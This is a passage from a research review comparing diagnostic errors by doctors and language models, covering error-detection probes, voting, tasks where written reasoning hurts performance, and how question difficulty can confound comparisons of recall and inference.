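| Qwen, layer 23, strongest push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. Strengthening the hazard features in Qwen changed nothing, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating. But they report no check like Liu's refusal test, so the intervention may have failed to reach the output.

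The strongest push produced a net gain of 15 detected hazards but left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test an equally strong push in a random direction. At half the strength, a push in the chosen direction gained ten hazards and one in a random direction lost six, which suggests that the direction mattered. But this comparison covers only hazards. A push that made the model more likely to flag any case would also catch more hazards, while causing false alarms among the 256 harmless cases.

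### Withholding an answer or choosing another

An operator can use a warning signal without altering the model, by withholding doubtful answers or sending them to a person. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe this way. Liu tested the idea with another probe, which predicted whether an answer was right but not the kind of error. The table compares that probe's AUROC with those of other signals.

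| Signal | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.716 | 0.610 |
| Best of five simple confidence measures | 0.530 | 0.569 |
| Confidence stated by the model | Not reported | 0.635 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.804 | Not reported |

The agreement figure of 0.804 appears to come from the training questions, so it is comparable to the probe's 0.716 on held-out answers from the same set, not to 0.610. Liu attributes most of the probe's decline on new questions to a change in settings, since the model chose its words more randomly when producing the training answers. A probe this sensitive to settings would need checking before each new use.

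On the new questions, the probe did slightly better than the simple confidence measures, but no better than asking the model how confident it was. Asking required changing the prompt, though, which lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points. The probe doesn't change the answer and needs only one attempt, while measuring agreement takes ten.

Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest probe confidence raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Voting, which takes the most common of ten answers, reached 72.7% without withholding any. Voting corrects every overthinking error by definition, since the model gets those questions right most of the time, but it corrected only 18.6% of the other errors.

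A probe can also choose among several answers to the same question. In Orgad and colleagues' trivia test, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions that Mistral 7B usually answered wrongly or inconsistently. In Liu's medical test, the probe had little or no advantage over a simple vote. With three answers, the probe reached 70.6% accuracy and voting reached 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten answers, voting did slightly better, at 72.7% against 70.7%.

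## How far does the comparison between doctors and models hold?

Doctors and language models make some similar mistakes, but often for different reasons. Research on people can help predict where extra reasoning might harm a model, but it is a poor guide to the cause. In both fields, differences in how hard the problems are can make the choice between fast recall and stepwise inference seem to predict errors better than it does. No study in either field has yet met all the conditions for a fair test.

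### Point by point

| | Doctors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | Often right, but a recent look-alike case can mislead | Often right, but a familiar name or pattern can mislead |
| Slower answers | Can fail if the doctor can't tell similar diseases apart | Can fail when the model retrieves a fact or uses a result |
| Missing knowledge | Reflection rarely makes up for it | Written reasoning rarely makes up for it |
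| Extra reasoning | Helps most on hard or misleading cases within the doctor's knowledge | Helps most on mathematics and other long calculations |
| Working memory | About four items | The whole prompt, though models pick wrong items from long texts |
| Fatigue | Lowers vigilance | None |
| Asking again | The doctor remembers the first answer | Each attempt can start afresh |
| Changing the process | Indirectly, through instructions or training | Directly, by altering activations |

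Doctors and models are most alike when they lack knowledge, because reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both memory and the question and can't be inferred from what is there. The comparison is weaker for working memory. Sánchez attributes some human errors to fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, none of which tires a model. Models have different limits, such as a fixed number of layers.

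Experience may also affect doctors and models differently. Practice can turn a doctor's step-by-step analysis into recognition. By contrast, Pan and colleagues describe small transformers that first memorised the answers to multi-step questions and began to chain the facts only after much more training, often suddenly. If large models develop in the same way, an expert doctor's fast answer could come from recognition, while a well-trained model's could come from chaining facts.

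Low confidence is a partial warning sign of error in both doctors and models. In the study by Staal and colleagues, residents' confidence averaged 63% in correct diagnoses, 54% in errors that matched the misleading practice case, and 47% in other errors. The difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance. If it is real, doctors find it harder to notice errors that come from a ready association, much as models tend to repeat the familiar but wrong answer to a medical question. Residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy, so it barely helped identify the weaker diagnosticians.

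### Similar mistakes, different access

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models the same everyday puzzles. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose what happens to the soup. The soup gets colder, but people and models often got this wrong. People answered 71% of the puzzles correctly on average, and the kinds of puzzle they found hard were also hard for Gemma 4 12B (correlation 0.89). Some of these errors are understandable, because a reader may assume that a story wouldn't mention the stove unless it mattered.

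Studdiford and Lupyan then altered neurons in the models and found that those responding to particular content contributed more to the resemblance with people than those responding to the structure of a situation. They conclude that people also rely heavily on pattern matching. That is plausible, but nobody can run the same intervention on a person, and two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. The resemblance may also weaken as models improve, since DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) were more accurate than people and resembled them less.

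### Response time and depth of computation

Recall and latent chaining take a model the same amount of time, so the nearest equivalent of a doctor's response time is the number of tokens a model writes before answering. That number is often higher for questions that take people longer to answer.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that having to carry in arithmetic slowed people down when the numbers were written in digits but not in words. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also wrote significantly more for problems with carrying when the numbers were in digits, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a strong link between this model's token counts and people's response times, even after accounting for the extra time it takes to read longer questions.

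*Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 invented words, found the link in o4-mini but not in reasoning models generally. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 writes more about sentences that people find confusing, but it also gets stuck in loops and keeps writing after it has reached an answer. Some of the extra length is therefore not useful computation.

Even a perfect correlation would show only that the same questions demand more effort from both doctors and models. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) makes the same point about its own results from comparing people and models on content moderation.

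### Tasks in which thinking makes people worse

Liu, Geng and colleagues tested the comparison directly in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They took six psychology tasks on which deliberating or explaining makes people perform worse, and gave them to models of the time with and without written reasoning. They expected written reasoning to hurt performance only where the reason people fail also applied to models.

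| Task | Why thinking harms people | Effect of written reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether strings follow a hidden grammar | They look for a definite rule instead of trusting a general impression | GPT-4o fell from 94% to 63% |
| Recognising a face | They describe separate features and lose the overall arrangement | GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 95% |
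| Learning labels that have exceptions | They look for a general rule | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | They first explain how both statements could be true | GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% on one set, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68% |
| Matching water levels in tilted cups | Words replace a more accurate imagined movement | No significant change |
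| Choosing the best of four apartments | They can't remember all the details | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best |

The models' performance fell on the first three tasks, as predicted. The apartment task shows most clearly why a human failure may not carry over to models. People saw 48 statements briefly and had to decide from memory, whereas the models had 320 statements in the prompt and could consult them all while reasoning.

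The task with exceptions comes closest to testing recall against inference. The models had to label ten vehicles and were told after each guess whether it was right. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. After one pass through the list, the prompt therefore contained every correct label. GPT-4o usually got a perfect score on the second or third pass when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score the general rule would give, so it seems to have worked out a rule when it only needed to look up the answer.

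This was not an exact replication, because people in the original study gave their explanations after hearing whether they were right, while the models reasoned before each guess. The evidence from faces is also uneven. Two of the six models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without written reasoning, so their further declines mean little. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the harm from describing a face replicates in people, though its size depends on when they describe it.

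Liu and colleagues call the evidence for their prediction "overwhelming", which is too strong a word for results from three tasks in each group. Three of the tasks showed no consistent harm. They tried many variations of these and acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might have removed the harm. In the abstract of the final version, published in 2025, they call the effects in these tasks "mixed".

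There is better evidence for the narrower claim that studies of human overthinking are a good place to look for questions on which written reasoning will hurt a model's performance, even if they can't explain each failure. A conference poster by Liu and colleagues compares their 50 results on tasks from psychology with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' tests of written reasoning. Written reasoning hurt performance more often, and by more, on the psychology tasks.

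### Later tests on reasoning models

The original study included one early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored up to 36.3 points below GPT-4o. Later studies have mostly used related tasks instead of repeating the original six. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could work out the rules of games from short records of play. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

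However, the models differed in size as well as in whether they reasoned. The study used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer, including its own, was right.

Jin and colleagues support their result with a formula for the error e after each step of reasoning:

e(k) = (1 − γα) e(k−1) − γε(k)

Here γ is the size of each correction, α is how well the step addresses the question, and ε is random noise. They argue that the expected error falls to a minimum and then rises as the model keeps reasoning. But if γ and α stay constant and α is positive, the error only levels off. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and a noise variance of 1, an expected squared error of 4 falls to 1.25, then 0.56, then 0.39, and approaches 0.33. In this model, longer reasoning can do harm only if the steps change along the way, for example by becoming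 less relevant.

The closest later counterpart to the grammar task gave mixed results. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) taught parts of artificial languages to GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The reasoning model was closer to human adults in how it formed plurals. But it rejected nearly all the whole sentences it was given to judge, including the grammatical ones, while GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones. According to o3-mini's own explanation, it had compared each sentence with the examples it had seen. If that account is accurate, it was relying on recall despite being trained to reason.

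Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that written reasoning can hurt models partly because it puts distance between the examples and the answer, a cause that probably has no close human equivalent. Across 16 models and nine sets of pattern-finding problems, immediate answers beat written reasoning by an average of 5.1 points. Accuracy generally fell even when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets between the examples and the answer instead of reasoning. Moving the reasoning before the examples recovered much but not all of the loss. Filler had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, so extra text may help a model recall facts but make it worse at following a pattern in the prompt. Models trained to reason at length used 40 times as many tokens but did no better than ordinary models answering immediately.

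Tests that switch reasoning on and off in a single model avoid comparing different models. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which covers tasks such as checking for palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B given four examples scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. *BrainBench* (2026) found that reasoning helped with questions about social intent but could hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was right.

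Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, also held the question constant. In one task, the model is told it has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has, but the prompt also contains irrelevant mathematics. They collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This steep decline did not appear when they instead varied how much reasoning they asked for.

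The contrast was sharper for o3-mini on logic puzzles. It solved more puzzles when the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget, yet among its answers to the same puzzle, the longer ones were more often wrong. A model may write more when it gets into difficulty. Doctors' slow diagnoses are also more often wrong, although slowing down doesn't appear to cause the errors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning goes with failure on questions about other people's beliefs, but also that limiting the length reduced the problem, which suggests that longer reasoning causes some of the failures there.

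### How difficulty can imitate an effect of the route

Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. It tends to recall answers to the easy questions and work out answers to the hard ones step by step, but it gets 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones wrong whichever method it uses.

| | Recall | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 400 answers, 40 errors | 100 answers, 10 errors |
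| Hard questions | 100 answers, 50 errors | 400 answers, 200 errors |
| All questions | 500 answers, 90 errors (18%) | 500 answers, 210 errors (42%) |

A detector that flags every chained answer would catch 210 of the 300 errors, or 70%, and wrongly flag 290 of the 700 correct answers, or 41%. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is one half plus half the difference between these rates:

0.5 + (0.700 − 0.414) / 2 = 0.64

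The AUROC is 0.5 among the easy questions alone and among the hard ones alone. Flagging the hard questions without looking inside the model would score 0.74, and adding the route would not raise that score.

Differences in difficulty can also hide a real benefit. Suppose chaining lowers the error rate from 12% to 8% on easy questions and from 60% to 45% on hard ones. With the same division of questions, recall would produce 108 errors in 500 answers (21.6%) and chaining 188 (37.6%). Chaining would look much worse overall despite being more accurate on both easy and hard questions, and an operator who relied on the totals would steer the model toward recall.

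Researchers also need to measure how difficult a task is for the system they are testing. Irrelevant mathematics in the question can make it hard for a model to count an apple and an orange, a task that is trivial for a person.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of whether the route predicts errors would meet six conditions:

1. *The same questions by both routes.* Repeating an identical prompt won't achieve this for immediate answers, because the activations that lead to the first word are practically the same each time. Researchers would have to reword the question, train the model differently or intervene.
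2. *Matched difficulty.* Where the questions do differ, recalled and chained answers should come from questions that are equally hard for that model.
3. *A reading before the answer.* This rules out circuits traced afterwards.
4. *A comparison with cheaper signals.* These include the model's confidence and how often repeated attempts agree.
5. *New tasks.* The signal should also work on questions unlike those used to find it.
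6. *An intervention that switches the route.* If the errors then change as predicted, the route probably contributes to them and doesn't merely accompany them.

The statistical part of the test checks whether the last term below improves predictions on new questions:

log-odds of an error = a + b × difficulty + c × confidence + d × agreement + e × route

Researchers would test whether the route predicts the failure mode by running the same check on wrong answers only, with the kind of error as the outcome. Whoever labels the errors must not know the route or infer the label from the type of question.

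Four of the studies of model internals each meet some of the conditions.

| Study | Matched difficulty | Reading before the answer | Better than confidence | New tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | Partly: the model knew both facts | Yes | Not compared | Not tested | Repaired some wrong answers |
| Hong and colleagues | Partly: two halves of one exam | Yes | Not compared | Not tested for errors | Pushed models towards reasoning or memory |
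| Orgad and colleagues | No | Yes, but a weaker signal | Yes, once the model had answered | Mostly failed | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Partly: equal numbers of operations | No | Yes | Mostly failed | Corrected two errors |

None of the four studies tests whether knowing the route, recall or reasoning, helps predict errors once difficulty and confidence are known. Orgad and colleagues' probe detects errors but doesn't identify the route. Hong and colleagues' direction is meant to identify the route, but they didn't use it to predict errors. Ramdan's direction separates recall from reasoning before the model answers, but it may depend on how the questions are worded. The study of failures on medical exams compared its probe for correctness with repeated sampling, but its signal for one kind of error was close to chance before the model began to answer.

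The experiments on doctors have the opposite strengths. Some trials randomly assigned doctors to hurry or take care and gave them all the same cases, which controls for case difficulty. The instructions changed how fast the doctors worked, but the trials did not establish whether they used recall or stepwise inference.

With a model, researchers could randomly assign which questions it answers by recall and which by inference if they trained it on invented facts. They would teach it all the individual facts and give it practice in combining them, then randomly choose half of the remaining two-step questions and teach it those answers directly. The model could recall those answers but would have to infer the rest by combining facts. Random selection would make the two halves about equally hard before the extra training. Suppressing the bridge entity, which links the two facts, should then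 damage mainly the inferred answers, which would confirm that the model reaches the two sets of answers differently.

The researchers could also use such a model to test whether the routes fail differently. If they later changed one of the underlying facts, a chained answer should change with it, while a recalled answer should stay the same and become out of date. Finally, they would try to predict both kinds of error from internal readings alone, without knowing which answers the model had learned directly.

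Pan and colleagues describe a less demanding variant of such a test. It would use small transformers that memorise first and chain inferences later, so the same network could be tested on the same questions at two stages of training. But more training also changes other things, so a difference in errors between the stages would be weaker evidence than a difference between randomly chosen questions.
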